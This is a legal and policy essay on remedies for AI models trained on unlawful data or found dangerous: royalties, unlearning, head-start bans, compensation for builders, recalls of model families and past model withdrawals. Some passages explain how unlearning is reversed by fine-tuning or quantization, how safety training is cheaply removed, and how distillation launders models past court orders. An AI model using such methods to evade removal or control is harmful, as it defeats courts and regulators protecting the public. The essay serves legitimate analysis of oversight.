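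A royalty spares a builder the expense of switching models and avoids interrupting its customers, but the amount is hard to set. A&O Shearman's *DOJ and USPTO Urge Courts to Consider Injunctions for Nonpracticing Patentees* describes a statement in which US officials recalled a complaint that calculating a reasonable royalty calls for the talents of "a conjurer". That complaint was about patents, which at least define what they cover, and a royalty for a model may be harder to set because the model may draw on millions of works.

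Alternatively, Wilf-Townsend suggests charging a fee each time a model produces something too close to the plaintiff's work. This would give the operator a reason to prevent such outputs without requiring the judge to choose the technical method. But the judge would have to decide how close is too close, such as whether the builder owes the fee when 90% of a passage is identical, or 80%. Someone would also have to count the outputs, and a builder that runs the model on its own servers might be the only one able to do so.

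A royalty can also encourage developers to infringe first and pay later. *Restoring Deterrence* calls this "efficient infringement" and proposes multiplying damages when an injunction isn't available. Suppose a licence costs $1 million and an infringer has a 40% chance of getting caught. If a court charges only the price of the licence, infringing costs $400,000 on average. The court would have to charge $2.5 million to remove the advantage.

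A multiplied royalty makes sense for a developer that chose its training data, but under Lemley's reasoning about deterrence, a good-faith builder should pay only the ordinary rate.

Wilf-Townsend points out that a private plaintiff who wins a deletion order can sell the defendant permission to keep the model. A regulator can't easily do the same, because it would be accepting money to let a violation continue.

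### Removing the unlawful part

Complying with the *i4i* injunction was relatively easy because the infringing editor was one of thousands of features in Word, and few customers used it. Models seldom have a part that can be removed so easily. If the unlawful data went only into a builder's fine-tuning, the builder can discard the changes, Δ, and return to the lawful base model, w, but there is no lawful model to return to if the unlawful data went into w itself.

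Some models have separable parts. A mixture-of-experts model, for example, sends each piece of text to a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. Mukherjee and Chang would let a court disable only the tainted experts until the developer rebuilds them. This might not remove all the effects of the tainted data, because these models usually also have shared layers that process all text and may have learned from the same data.

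Developers can make removal easier by planning for it. *AI Model Disgorgement* (Achille, Kearns and colleagues, 2023) describes a method in which a developer divides its data into groups called shards, trains a separate sub-model on each and combines the results. If the data in one shard is found to be unlawful, the developer can drop that sub-model. In image classification tests, removing an example this way took as little as 0.3% of the computation needed for full retraining, but the model made more mistakes. The method also fails if the unlawful material is spread over every shard.

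The easiest fix is to add a filter that blocks certain outputs, without changing the model's weights. This may work when the model runs on the developer's servers, but anyone who runs an open-weight model can switch the filter off. The EDPB therefore tells authorities to consider whether a firm deploying the model could get around such safeguards.

#### Retraining and unlearning

The surest remedy is to retrain the model from scratch without the unlawful data. Achille and colleagues at Amazon thought it impractical to do this for a very large model each time someone requests a removal. They also warned that a retrained model can behave differently enough to disrupt systems that depend on the old one. Even if the developer fully fixed its own model, every builder would have to repeat its fine-tuning on the new weights.

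A developer that saved copies of the model during training could go back to the last copy made before it used the unlawful data and continue training from there with lawful data. Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues recommend this method in *Position* (2026). It saves a lot of computing if the developer added the unlawful data near the end of training, but almost none if the data was mixed in from the beginning.

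Unlearning alters the finished model instead. It is much cheaper, but tests published in 2024 found that the material often remains recoverable. In one, reported in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger applied unlearning methods to a set of facts, then retrained the model on some of those facts and tested it on the others. Accuracy on the others returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. Much of the information had apparently remained in the model after unlearning, even though it no longer appeared in the model's answers.

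Even an ordinary technical step can bring the material back. Many builders quantize a model, which means storing its weights with fewer digits to save memory. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested how this affects unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities. On average, the models retained 21% of the targeted knowledge before quantization and 83% after it. A builder could therefore quantize a model that had passed a test and restore the removed material by accident.

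A more promising method, from *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025), begins with ordinary unlearning. The developer then copies the model, damages the copy's weights with random noise and trains it to imitate the unlearned model. In small-scale tests on language and arithmetic, the result was as resistant to attempts to restore the lost ability as a model retrained from scratch on filtered data, and producing it took 60–80% as much computing. Distillation, which can be used to launder a model, can also help to clean one. Mukherjee and Chang would still presume the new model tainted, so its developer would have to prove that the cleaning had worked.

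Utsunomiya and colleagues argue that no such repair can cure the original infringement. They assume, for the sake of argument, that unlearning works perfectly, so the altered model responds to every input exactly as a model retrained without the data would. Even then, they say, the developer infringed when it copied the works, just as a thief who returns stolen goods has still committed theft.

This is a good argument for holding the developer liable for what it did, but a weaker one for banning the repaired model. An injunction is meant to prevent future harm, and a builder that took no part in the training didn't make the original copies. The EDPB's opinion takes a similar approach to privacy. If a firm can demonstrate that running a model no longer involves personal data, EU data protection law does not apply to running it, and the earlier violation should not affect that use. The firm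 must do more than assert that the model is anonymous.

A court could therefore accept unlearning as a cure if an independent expert tried hard to restore the material and failed. The expert should at least try further fine-tuning and quantization, and should test the exact model the builder will use. Mukherjee and Chang would also have the expert register the method in advance, so that nobody can choose the most favorable test afterwards.

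### Taking away the head start

A developer whose model passes such a test still keeps the time it saved by breaking the law. Trade secret law addresses this with temporary bans. The official comment to the Uniform Trade Secrets Act says a ban should last only long enough to remove the lead gained over honest competitors. It cites a dispute between two ski makers, in which the ban was limited to the time the defendant would have needed to discover the secrets lawfully. Mukherjee and Chang would let courts do the same with AI models.

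Suppose a developer releases a model in January, but licensing the data properly would have delayed it until October. The court could ban the model for nine months. AI moves so fast that this might destroy most of the model's commercial value, so the ban can be much harsher than it sounds. It can also be too weak if the developer spends the nine months using the model to train a successor, so it would have to cover internal use as well as sales.

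Courts rarely have a reason to apply such a ban to a good-faith builder. If the weights were free to download, the builder's rivals could have used them on the same day. The builder may have saved money compared with a rival that paid for a lawfully trained model, but a royalty can offset that saving.

### Compensation and a hearing

A good-faith builder that has to switch models or pay a royalty bears a cost that the developer caused. The simplest way to make the developer reimburse it would be a settlement or a regulator's order, because builders that took a free model usually have no claim of their own. The payment should cover any royalty and the necessary costs of switching, but not the profits the builder hoped to make, because covering those would encourage builders to rely on doubtful models.

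A company connected to the developer could submit inflated compensation claims to move money out of the plaintiff's reach, so builders should have to show invoices and disclose their ties to the developer. A developer that gives its model away might also face claims from thousands of strangers. Without a cap on compensation, that risk could discourage even careful developers from publishing weights.

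Builders also need a chance to speak before a court decides what happens to their models. In the Qualcomm appeal, the phone network Sprint could only file a brief as an outsider. It asked for a continuing royalty instead of the ban but didn't get one. At a hearing on remedies, builders could give evidence about how long they need to switch and dispute claims that their models descend from the banned one.

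When a model has 200,000 derivatives, a judge can't hear from everyone who owns one. Builders could file a short form, and the judge could hear a few representatives of each kind of use. For disputed models, Mukherjee and Chang propose a two-stage inquiry. The developer first hands over its training records in confidence. If those don't settle the question, a neutral expert examines the model and reports only conclusions, which protects trade secrets.

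The defendant might recruit friendly customers to exaggerate their hardship, so the judge can ask who is paying for each builder's lawyers. The defendant might also use the weeks before the hearing to move copies elsewhere. To guard against this, the judge can wait to announce the hearing until after ordering the defendant to preserve its records and stop distributing the weights.

### Three builders under one order

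Suppose a group of authors sues the developer of an open-weight model on March 1, 2027, for copying their books. The complaint names the model, and newspapers report it. On June 1, 2028, the court rules for the authors and finds that the weights can reproduce passages from the books. The authors have also sued three firms that use the model or a derivative of it. (The case and its figures are invented.)

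The first firm makes software for medical clinics. In March 2026 it fine-tuned the model to draft appointment letters, after checking the licence and finding no lawsuit. The second is a start-up that began building a study assistant on the model in May 2027 and has spent $600,000. The third firm, run by three of the developer's former engineers, distilled the model in July 2028 and now serves the developer's old customers.

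| | Clinic software firm | Start-up | Former engineers' company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had notice when it began? | No | Yes, because a search would have found the lawsuit | Yes |
| Current model | May keep it | Must replace it | Must withdraw it if the company is acting with the developer |
| Time to switch | As long as it needs, if it chooses to switch | 90 days | None for the company, and a short supervised period for its customers |
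| Payment to the authors | Ordinary royalty | Higher royalty during the 90 days | Damages and profits |
| Compensation from the developer | Royalty or switching costs | None | None |

The clinic firm earns $400,000 a year from the letters and would have to spend $150,000 to change models. If the court sets the royalty at 1%, the firm pays $4,000 a year, so switching would cost more than 37 years of royalties. The authors lose little, because appointment letters don't compete with novels. The firm could correct errors in its model but not build new products on it, and it would lose its protection if the developer bought the firm.

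The start-up is a harder case. In May 2027 the authors had only made an accusation, and the start-up may honestly have expected them to lose. The EDPB's opinion gives particular weight to findings by a court or regulator, and there were none yet. But the start-up took a risk that the clinic firm never had the chance to consider, and it could have chosen another model before spending anything, so its $600,000 deserves little weight. The 90 days are mainly for its students, who may be in the middle of a course.

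Whether the order against the developer reaches the third company depends on the connection between the two. If the engineers raised their own money and won their customers independently, the order would not bind them under *Alemite*. The authors would need a separate case against them, and the distilled model might contain none of the books. If the developer financed the company, or gave it saved answers and a customer list, the company is helping to evade the order, and the court could stop it immediately and add a head-start ban.

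The package would still miss some evasion. A developer could secretly help a firm that looks independent, and the tests for distillation would not reveal who paid for the work. But that firm would gain little from claiming to be a good-faith builder, because it started after notice and could therefore claim no right to keep the model.

### When money can't repair the harm

The clinic firm can keep its model because the authors can be paid for the use of their books. The result should change if the same model can give a user reliable instructions for making a dangerous virus. A royalty would not protect the potential victims, and neither would a cut-off date, because the version from March 2026 could be as dangerous as one from 2028.

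A judge would need to compare the risk of each further day with the harm of switching the model off. Suppose the 1% chance that an honest builder's copy causes $1 billion of harm, used earlier to compare the costs of mistakes, is the risk over a year. The expected harm is about $27,000 a day. If the clinic firm loses $5,000 a day without its model, it should stop at once. If a hospital would lose the equivalent of $100,000 a day in delayed treatment, a few days to arrange a substitute might be justified. Nobody could estimate such a risk precisely, but it would have to be very small to justify a six-month wind-down.

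Unlearning is also less reassuring for a dangerous model, because if it fails, someone may use the restored ability to kill people. In a copyright case, a few passages may reappear and the author can claim more money. The builder of a dangerous model should therefore switch it off until an expert has tested the repair. A court might let an important service continue on a guarded server that accepts only certain kinds of questions, as long as the builder gives up its own copy of the weights.

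Many privacy cases fall in between. The EDPB advises authorities to consider the risk to individuals, the gravity of the violation, the amount of personal data and whether a remedy is technically and financially feasible. Authorities can order partial erasure or retraining before they consider deleting a whole model. A builder might reasonably keep a translation model that has memorised a few published names, but has a much weaker case for keeping a face recognition system trained on misused photographs.

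When a model is dangerous, its builder's good faith still affects who should pay for the shutdown. The clinic firm would give up its model to protect other people, which is a strong reason to compensate it.

#### If the fund is empty or slow

One objection is that the developer may not have enough money to pay everyone. Suppose it has $30 million left when the case ends. It owes the plaintiffs $25 million, and 200 builders each need $200,000 to switch, so the claims total $65 million. If everyone receives the same percentage of what they are owed, each builder gets about $92,000. If the plaintiffs are paid in full first, each builder gets $25,000.

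Even a solvent defendant may pay slowly. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay copyright owners $1.5 billion over pirated books. Mukherjee and Chang recount that the judge postponed preliminary approval that September and demanded a detailed list of the works. *The Rio Times* reported that final approval came in July 2026. A start-up with three months of cash could close long before it received any money from a similar process.

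Public funds can fall short too. The "rip and replace" programme for Huawei and ZTE equipment began with $1.9 billion. In 2022 the Federal Communications Commission told carriers that it could cover only about 40% of their costs, and Congress did not provide for the rest until December 2024.

One reply is to rely less on the fund. If a wind-down is safe, it reduces the builder's loss without anyone having to compensate the builder. A builder that owes the plaintiff a royalty could also withhold payments until they cover its switching costs, and the plaintiff would have to collect that sum from the developer. This would shift part of the risk that the developer is insolvent onto the plaintiff, who is also innocent, so a court might let the builder withhold only half.

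A legislature could also secure the money earlier by requiring large developers to carry insurance or post a bond before releasing a model. Judges probably couldn't create such a scheme on their own, because the Supreme Court held in *Grupo Mexicano v. Alliance Bond Fund* (1999) that US federal courts generally can't freeze a defendant's assets just to secure a possible award of damages. Insurance would cost small developers proportionately more.

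Neither reply fully solves the problem for a dangerous model, because builders can't wait out a long wind-down and the losses may exceed what any insurance policy covers. There is a good case for using public money, since the public benefits from the shutdown. The government could pay builders early, based on their records, and later recover what it can from the developer. Late payment would harm builders, but the shutdown still shouldn't wait for the money, because delaying it could harm a great many other people.

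## What a court would have to do to recall a whole model family

If a model is dangerous enough to shut down before anyone has been paid, switching off the copies held by a few known builders won't be enough. Suppose a US court is asked to recall a model that can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. The court would have to establish the danger, define the model family, find the copies, bind the people who hold them, get hosting sites and cloud firms to act, confirm removal and deal with copies abroad. A failure at any step limits what later steps can achieve.

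### Proving the danger

A US court can't open an investigation of its own, so somebody has to sue. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff who fears a future injury must show that it is "certainly impending". A private citizen who worries about a pandemic would probably fail that test. A state attorney general might do better with a public nuisance claim. Either plaintiff must also show that the defendant broke a law, and American law has no general rule against possessing a model because of what it can do.

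Once a suitable case is under way, the court can make the defendant hand over the model for testing and can appoint its own expert.

A court may learn little about a model's descendants by testing the original. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung 2025) reviews evidence that builders can cheaply undo a model's safety training, and can weaken it by accident when they fine-tune on harmless data. It also cites a study of improvements made after training, such as teaching a model to use a search engine. Most of these raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Since a descendant could be more dangerous than the model the expert tested, or could have lost the dangerous ability altogether, the court would need to have a sample of descendants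 tested too.

### Defining the family

Rule 65(d)(1) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires an injunction to describe in reasonable detail what it forbids. An order against a model "and everything derived from it" might not meet that standard, because a builder who merged a third-generation descendant into another model might not know whether the order applied.

A judge could add a test of ability, so that the order covered only descendants that can still give useful help with the virus. The Suno order similarly defined its target by the songs a model held. The test would spare a builder whose small translation model couldn't give such help. But the judge could hardly publish a detailed test of virus-making ability, and builders can't easily obey a standard they can't read. Approved laboratories could run the test in confidence and report only whether a model passed.

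The judge would still need proof of descent, and the tests for it are least reliable for distilled models.

### Finding the copies

Parties to a lawsuit can subpoena people outside it, so a hosting site might have to produce its download records, and a cloud company might have to produce its customer account records. Those records show who took the first copy but not what happened to it afterwards.

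*On the Modification and Revocation of Open Source Licenses* (Gagnon, Benjamin and colleagues, 2024) explains why the copies and later versions of a model can't all be traced. Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub use git, which gives each user a complete, independent copy. The copy never reports back to its source, and nobody can disable it remotely. A later version may also descend from an abandoned project, where no maintainer is left to pass a warning down the chain.

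### Binding the people who hold them

Wilf-Townsend uses Meta's Llama as his example. An order for Meta to delete it would not reach the millions of copies held by others, or the tens of thousands of developers who have built software on it. He doubts that this settles whether a court should issue the order. Deletion may do the plaintiff little good once the weights have spread, but it may be unfair to let a defendant benefit from having spread them. He concludes that individual lawsuits may be unable to deal with the harms of open-weight models.

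The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. CASA, Inc.* (2025) would make it hard for a judge to bind every holder at once. Three district courts had blocked an executive order on birthright citizenship for everyone in the country, including people who hadn't sued. The Court held, six to three, that such "universal" injunctions probably exceed the power Congress gave federal courts in 1789, which covers only remedies similar to the ones courts granted then.

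Although *CASA* was about whom an injunction protects, and a recall depends on whom it commands, the Court's reasoning still counts against a recall order addressed to everyone, perhaps even more strongly. The Court quoted an 1802 English ruling that "you cannot have an injunction except against a party to the suit". It also accepted that a court may give the parties complete relief, even if outsiders benefit. A plaintiff could argue that only the removal of every copy would make her safe. That might justify very broad duties for the developer, but it wouldn't make anyone else a defendant.

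The opinion describes one old way to bind a group. In a 1676 case, a parson sued the lead miners of a parish, who named four of the miners to defend the suit for all of them. The modern version is the class action, and Rule 23 allows a class to be sued as well as to sue. A plaintiff might therefore name a few holders to represent all of them. The representatives' defences would have to be typical of the group's, which is plausible for people who run identical, unmodified weights but much less plausible for a group that includes both an innocent clinic and the developer's former engineers.

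A judge can also order the defendant to ask for its copies back. In *Perfect Fit v. Acme Quilting* (1981), a federal appeals court upheld an order requiring a company to recall infringing packaging material from its customers. As with Rite Aid, the duty fell on the defendant, and the customers were free to ignore the request.

Because *CASA* rests on a statute, Congress could give courts wider powers. Holders would still have a constitutional right to a fair chance to be heard before losing their models.

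### Getting hosting sites and cloud firms to act

A hosting site can know about an injunction without helping the defendant disobey it. In *Blockowicz v. Williams* (2010), a family won an order for two people to remove defamatory posts. The posters didn't respond, and one website refused to take the posts down. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the site's inaction did not put it in "active concert" with the posters. A site that simply left a banned model online could make the same argument.

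The court's position is stronger in copyright cases. Section 512 of the Copyright Act encourages sites to remove infringing material when an owner complains, and lets a court order them to block access to it. Gagnon and colleagues point out that this procedure covers only copyright, and that no comparable standard exists for models that are harmful in other ways. A site hosting such a model might also rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects websites from most liability for what their users post, but nobody knows whether a court would treat model weights like other user posts.

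The All Writs Act is a bolder option. In *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), the Supreme Court used it to make a phone company help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialled, although the company had done nothing wrong. A judge might similarly order a cloud firm to switch off a defendant's account. Making the firm search every customer's machines for a banned model would be a far greater burden, and customers could defeat the search by encrypting their files.

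### Confirming removal and dealing with copies abroad

A judge can require the defendant to swear that it has deleted every copy, send an inspector to check, and punish a lie as contempt. These measures work for the machines the inspector knows about, but they can't rule out a copy on an employee's drive at home. A search for exact matches would also miss any altered copy. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists both removing unlawful material from models and verifying a model's properties as unsolved problems.

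A judge may order a defendant who is properly before the court to act in another country, a rule that *CASA* repeats in a footnote. The court could therefore order a Californian developer to wipe its servers in Ireland. It could not reach a stranger in Brazil who downloaded the weights unless a Brazilian court helped.

Foreign courts may refuse to enforce an American recall order. In 2017 the Supreme Court of Canada ordered Google to remove a company's websites from its search results worldwide, and a federal judge in California then blocked enforcement of the order in the United States.

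### Three ways a model can spread

How far a recall gets depends mainly on how the model reached its users.

| Step | Served only from the developer's computers | Open weights with many fine-tuned descendants | Students distilled by strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prove the danger | Test the model and its tuned versions | Test the original and a sample of descendants | Test each student separately |
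| Define the family | List the developer's files | Trace the weights, which is harder after merging | Often impossible to prove descent |
| Find the copies | Use the developer's records | Use download logs and public uploads | Look for heavy users in the teacher's logs |
| Bind the holders | The developer is already a party | Sue them separately or as a class | Sue them, if they broke any law |
| Get hosts to act | A cloud partner is probably the developer's agent | Mostly voluntary outside copyright | Mostly voluntary outside copyright |
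| Confirm removal | Inspect known servers | Inspect only the holders who were found | Inspect only the holders who were found |
| Deal with copies abroad | Order the developer to delete them | Needs foreign courts | Needs foreign courts |

#### A hosted model

Suppose a developer serves a model only from its own computers, where 2,000 customers also keep fine-tuned versions. If the developer switches off the base model, all of those versions stop working, even for customers who have saved their own changes to the weights. The recall could be complete within a day, so a judge who wants to protect a hospital that relies on the model has to arrange a substitute beforehand.

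A student model that a customer distilled last year keeps running after a recall, because it has its own weights on the customer's own machine. The developer's logs may show who requested unusually large numbers of answers, as Anthropic's did in February 2026, but heavy use doesn't prove that a customer distilled the model. The recall would also fail if a thief had already copied the developer's weights.

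#### An open-weight model

Suppose 10,000 people each hold one copy of an open-weight model or its descendants. In this invented example, investigators identify 60% of the holders, US courts have power over half of those, and 90% of that group obey the recall order. The recall removes 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 27% of the copies and leaves 7,300 in use. Perfect obedience would raise the share removed to only 30%, so better policing of known holders would achieve much less than finding more of them.

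Launderers would be harder to find than everyone else, so this 27% can't serve as the share of models within reach in the earlier comparison of broad and narrow orders. A company with a registered address and paying customers is easy to find and likely to obey, while someone planning an attack can keep a copy on a drive and tell no one. The recall might end most commercial use of the model and still leave it available to the people the recall was meant to stop.

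Removing a model from the main websites would still put it out of reach of some would-be attackers, since many are probably not persistent. But the benefit would be less than proportional to the number of copies deleted, because one surviving public copy can replace all the others.

#### Distilled students

If strangers have distilled the model, the family may be the wrong target. The plaintiff would have to prove that each student model was trained on the original's answers, then find a law that the student's owner broke by doing so. If a student can help someone make a virus, a public nuisance claim could rest on that ability, and the plaintiff wouldn't have to prove where the student came from. The plaintiff would still have to find and sue each owner.

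### Whether an open licence can force an update

The usual open licences don't let a developer withdraw permission because it has discovered a danger, so a developer can't use them to stop people whom a court can't reach. Gagnon and colleagues explain that someone who obtains software under an open licence can generally keep using it on the same terms forever. The MIT and BSD licences don't mention revocation. Users lose their rights under the GPL if they break its terms, and lose their patent rights under Apache 2.0 if they sue over patents in the software.

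A proposed new type of licence, marked with an M, as in "M-MIT", would let the developer make all users stop using a model, move to a newer version or accept new restrictions. The developer would have to act in good faith, treat all users alike and allow a reasonable time to comply. Users who had passed the model on would have to pass on the notice too. In one example, a developer releases a model that analyses body movement to prevent workplace accidents, then learns that others use it for mass surveillance. The developer bans that use and gives everyone 30 days to comply.

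If future models came with such a licence, a court could order the developer to use its right of revocation, and a builder who kept using the model would then be breaking the licence. But the developer would have to enforce it, and a developer that had just lost a lawsuit might not try very hard. If copyright doesn't protect weights, which is unsettled, the licence might bind only people who had agreed to it. Revoking the licence also wouldn't delete existing copies of the model.

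Gagnon and colleagues accept that some firms would avoid a model they might lose. They answer that many companies already design their products to run on several models. A revocable licence would also weaken a builder's reliance interest, because the builder would know from the start that permission could end.

### What regulators and legislatures can do

*Article 93* of the EU's AI Act, in the official text as of July 27, 2026, gives the European Commission, as regulator, express power to request that a provider restrict the availability of a general-purpose model, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can first hold talks with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the promise binding and close the matter.

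In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) wrote in May that these enforcement powers would begin on August 2, 2026. Amendments then under negotiation delayed other parts of the Act but left that date unchanged. The Commission can back a "request" with a fine of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would exceed €9 billion.

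The Commission can also prove danger more easily because it doesn't have to wait for an injured plaintiff. It can demand a provider's documents, and under the European Commission's *Article 92* it can appoint independent experts and ask for access to the model, including its source code. But it may be short of staff. Christoph describes the unit that supervises the riskiest models as small, and cites a recommendation that the supervisory team grow to at least 160 people by 2030.

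Finding the people who hold copies of a model and binding them to an order remains difficult. Article 93 is addressed to providers, and a provider that has released open weights cannot retrieve them, whether the order comes from the Commission or a US judge. The Act defines the recall of an AI system as a measure "aiming to" get it back or disable it, so if the same idea applies to models, a provider could comply by making a serious attempt. A builder who fine-tunes a model can also become a provider, but Commission guidelines from 2025 generally require the builder to have used more than a third of the computation that went into the original, and very few will have used that much.

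California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". That meant stopping the model's training and every copy and covered derivative that the developer controlled. The requirement would have worked well for a hosted model, but it did not cover open-weight copies held by others. Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by cost and size, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

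The state laws that followed are milder. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. Neither has a shutdown duty like the one in SB 1047. The reports might help prove in court that a model is dangerous, but they wouldn't help the court collect the copies.

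A legislature could go further by following consumer product law. After certain recalls, US law forbids anyone to sell the product, including shops that took no part in the proceedings. A similar statute could forbid people to host, sell or run a model once a regulator had listed it as dangerous. The ban would apply to everyone, so nobody would have to sue each holder first, though the regulator would still have to find them.

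### Duties on downstream developers

Williams and colleagues ask whether regulators should place duties directly on downstream developers, meaning those who modify someone else's model. The main argument for this is that rules for the original developer can fail. A fine-tuner may remove the safeguards that the original developer put in the model. The original developer can monitor customers or check their identity if it hosts the model, but many such measures are impractical once the weights are public. A company might also set up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning that it is forbidden to do itself. Direct duties would let a regulator act against whoever made the dangerous change and give honest builders clearer instructions.

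The main arguments against are that there are thousands of downstream developers, many too small to afford much compliance work, and that they may know too little about how the original model was made to assess its risks. Some might leave the market, and others might ignore the rules, expecting no one to check. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verifiable cases of harm from a modified model, though they note that it is hard to prove a harm is linked to a modification.

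They recommend voluntary guidance and duties on original developers first, with direct duties only if serious harm continues. Those duties would apply to someone who modifies a model that is already regulated and who either

- knowingly makes a significant change to its safeguards; or
- has other reasons to think the change could create an unacceptable risk, such as a warning from the original developer.

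Such a person would have to register and show that the modified model is acceptably safe.

This sensibly leaves most small builders alone, but it would help only a little with a recall. If an original model proves dangerous two years after its release, builders who never touched its safeguards won't be on the register, although their copies may be just as dangerous. Someone who distilled it into an unrelated student model won't be on the register either, because that person modified a different model. It would be more useful to require only that builders register any deployed derivative of the most capable models, with a contact address and the name of the base model. This would take honest builders little effort, though launderers would ignore it.

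### Objections from free speech and property

A developer or builder might argue that forcing them to delete a model violates the First Amendment. The closest precedent is probably *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), about a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. A federal appeals court accepted that computer code is speech, but upheld an order against posting the program because the order targeted what the code did. Weights seem easier to regulate than that program, since nobody reads them to learn an author's ideas. An order against a model's ability to design viruses would therefore have a fair chance of being upheld, but one based on the political content of its output should fail. A recall that included thousands of harmless descendants might also restrict more speech than the danger justified.

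Owners could also object that the government was taking their property. The Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use, and in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) the Supreme Court applied this to a farmer's raisins. But courts have long allowed the government to destroy some dangerous property without paying for it. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), Virginia had ordered landowners to cut down ornamental cedars because they carried a disease that was harmless to them but ruinous to nearby apple orchards. The owners had done nothing wrong, and a state court allowed them $100 for the cost of felling, but the Supreme Court held that the Constitution didn't entitle them to the value of the trees. A good-faith builder who had to destroy a dangerous model might be in the same position, so any right to compensation would probably have to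 come from the legislature.

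## What happened when models and other digital files were withdrawn

No court appears to have tried to recall a dangerous model and everything derived from it. But developers and websites have withdrawn models for their own reasons, and courts have tried to stop other files from spreading. None of the model withdrawals followed a court's finding of grave danger, and nobody risked contempt of court by keeping a copy. These withdrawals are evidence of what a weak effort achieves, and a recall with legal force might do better.

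Withdrawing a model can reduce ordinary use by making the model harder to find and run, even if thousands of copies survive. But a single surviving copy can be enough to defeat a withdrawal meant to keep the model from someone determined to get it.

### LLaMA

On February 24, 2023, Meta offered its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for access and accepted a noncommercial licence. A week later, someone posted the whole package on the web forum 4chan, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. The link used BitTorrent, which lets users pass pieces of a file directly to one another, so no website has to host it. Other users promptly uploaded the model to GitHub and Hugging Face, and CyberScoop soon found it easy to download through various torrents.

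Meta responded with copyright takedown notices. In the notice it sent to GitHub on March 20, Meta (2023) complained about a project called llama-dl and said that all or most of other users' copies of it infringed in the same way. GitHub applied the notice to the entire network of 403 repositories (a repository is a project's online folder). It could do this only because it tracks which repositories users copied from which, and BitTorrent has no operator who could do the same.

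The notices also depended on Meta having a copyright in the weights. The argument in a draft reply posted on GitHub was that Meta had none, because the model was functional and came from public data. According to GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*, GitHub restores the content 10 to 14 days after a user formally objects, unless the owner sues. So a developer that relies on takedown notices may have to defend its copyright in court.

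In a U.S. Senate (2023) letter that June, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley asked Meta what notices it had sent and wrote that open models like LLaMA would always be available to bad actors. They also mentioned Alpaca, a chatbot that Stanford researchers had built from LLaMA. Stanford had taken Alpaca offline because of its wrong and troubling answers, not because of the leak. Nobody published an estimate of how much use Meta's notices prevented. In July Meta released Llama 2, LLaMA's successor, for anyone to download, which left it little reason to pursue the old copies.

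### WizardLM-2

Microsoft researchers released WizardLM-2 on April 15, 2024, and deleted it within hours. Android Authority reported that the developers apologised and said they had "accidentally missed" a required test for toxic output. By then, several people had downloaded the model and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*.

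OctoAI, a company that ran models for paying customers, had already put WizardLM-2 on its service and kept it there, listed as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned". The company explained this openly and said it planned to swap in other fine-tuned versions of the same base. Still, an investigator who searched hosting services for "WizardLM" would have missed the model.

OctoAI also had another firm, Vijil, run the kind of toxicity test that Microsoft had skipped. WizardLM-2 scored 98.33 out of 100, where higher is less toxic, and the base model Microsoft had built it from scored 89.46. OctoAI had a commercial interest in a good result. But if the scores are right, the model was safer than a base model that anyone could download, and hosts had no strong reason to withdraw it as Microsoft had.

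The withdrawal may have attracted users. OctoAI described a surge of interest from people on Reddit who assumed the model must be toxic. In July 2026, more than two years later, one re-uploaded copy, Hugging Face's *WizardLM-2-8x22B*, showed 9,808 downloads in a month. OpenRouter's *WizardLM-2 8x22B* (2024), a listing on a site that sells access to many models, still showed a price of 62 cents per million tokens in October 2026.

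### Stable Diffusion 1.5

The case for withdrawing Stable Diffusion 1.5 was much more serious. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the dataset behind this image generator included child sexual abuse material. According to Fortune (2023), the Observatory wanted the model to disappear from all but the darkest corners of the internet, and its researcher David Thiel suggested that legitimate platforms stop offering it for download.

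Eight months later the model was still the most popular image generator on Hugging Face, with over 6 million downloads in a month. That figure comes from IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024), an article by advocates who had been pressing the hosting sites to act. On August 29, 2024, Runway, the company that had published the model, deleted the model's repository. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reported that Runway called this a "planned deprecation" of code it no longer maintained. Hugging Face said it had not removed the model.

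Civitai, a site for sharing image models, kept offering Stable Diffusion 1.5 and hundreds of its derivatives. A spokesperson said the site would remove the model only if there was evidence of misuse. Copies also appeared on Hugging Face. One of them, *stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive*, is openly labeled as a re-upload of the page that Runway took down.

The deletion broke some software. Diffusers, a popular program for running image models, looked up certain settings in Runway's repository even when a user was loading a different model based on Stable Diffusion 1.5. With the repository gone, that lookup failed. Dhruv Nair, a developer working on a fix, told users that the program would still work if they had a saved copy, and that otherwise they could have it get the settings from DreamShaper, a derivative of the deleted model.

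For a few days, builders whose software depended on a web address lost service, while anyone with the weights saved on a drive was unaffected. A court order to delete a repository from a hosting site could cause similar accidental damage, though the court could avoid some of it by letting the site keep harmless settings files online.

Runway's model had six million monthly downloads before it was removed. Many were probably automatic requests from software, not new users, and nobody seems to have measured how many moved to other copies. The evidence therefore doesn't show whether the removal reduced ordinary use.

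### Withdrawals in 2025

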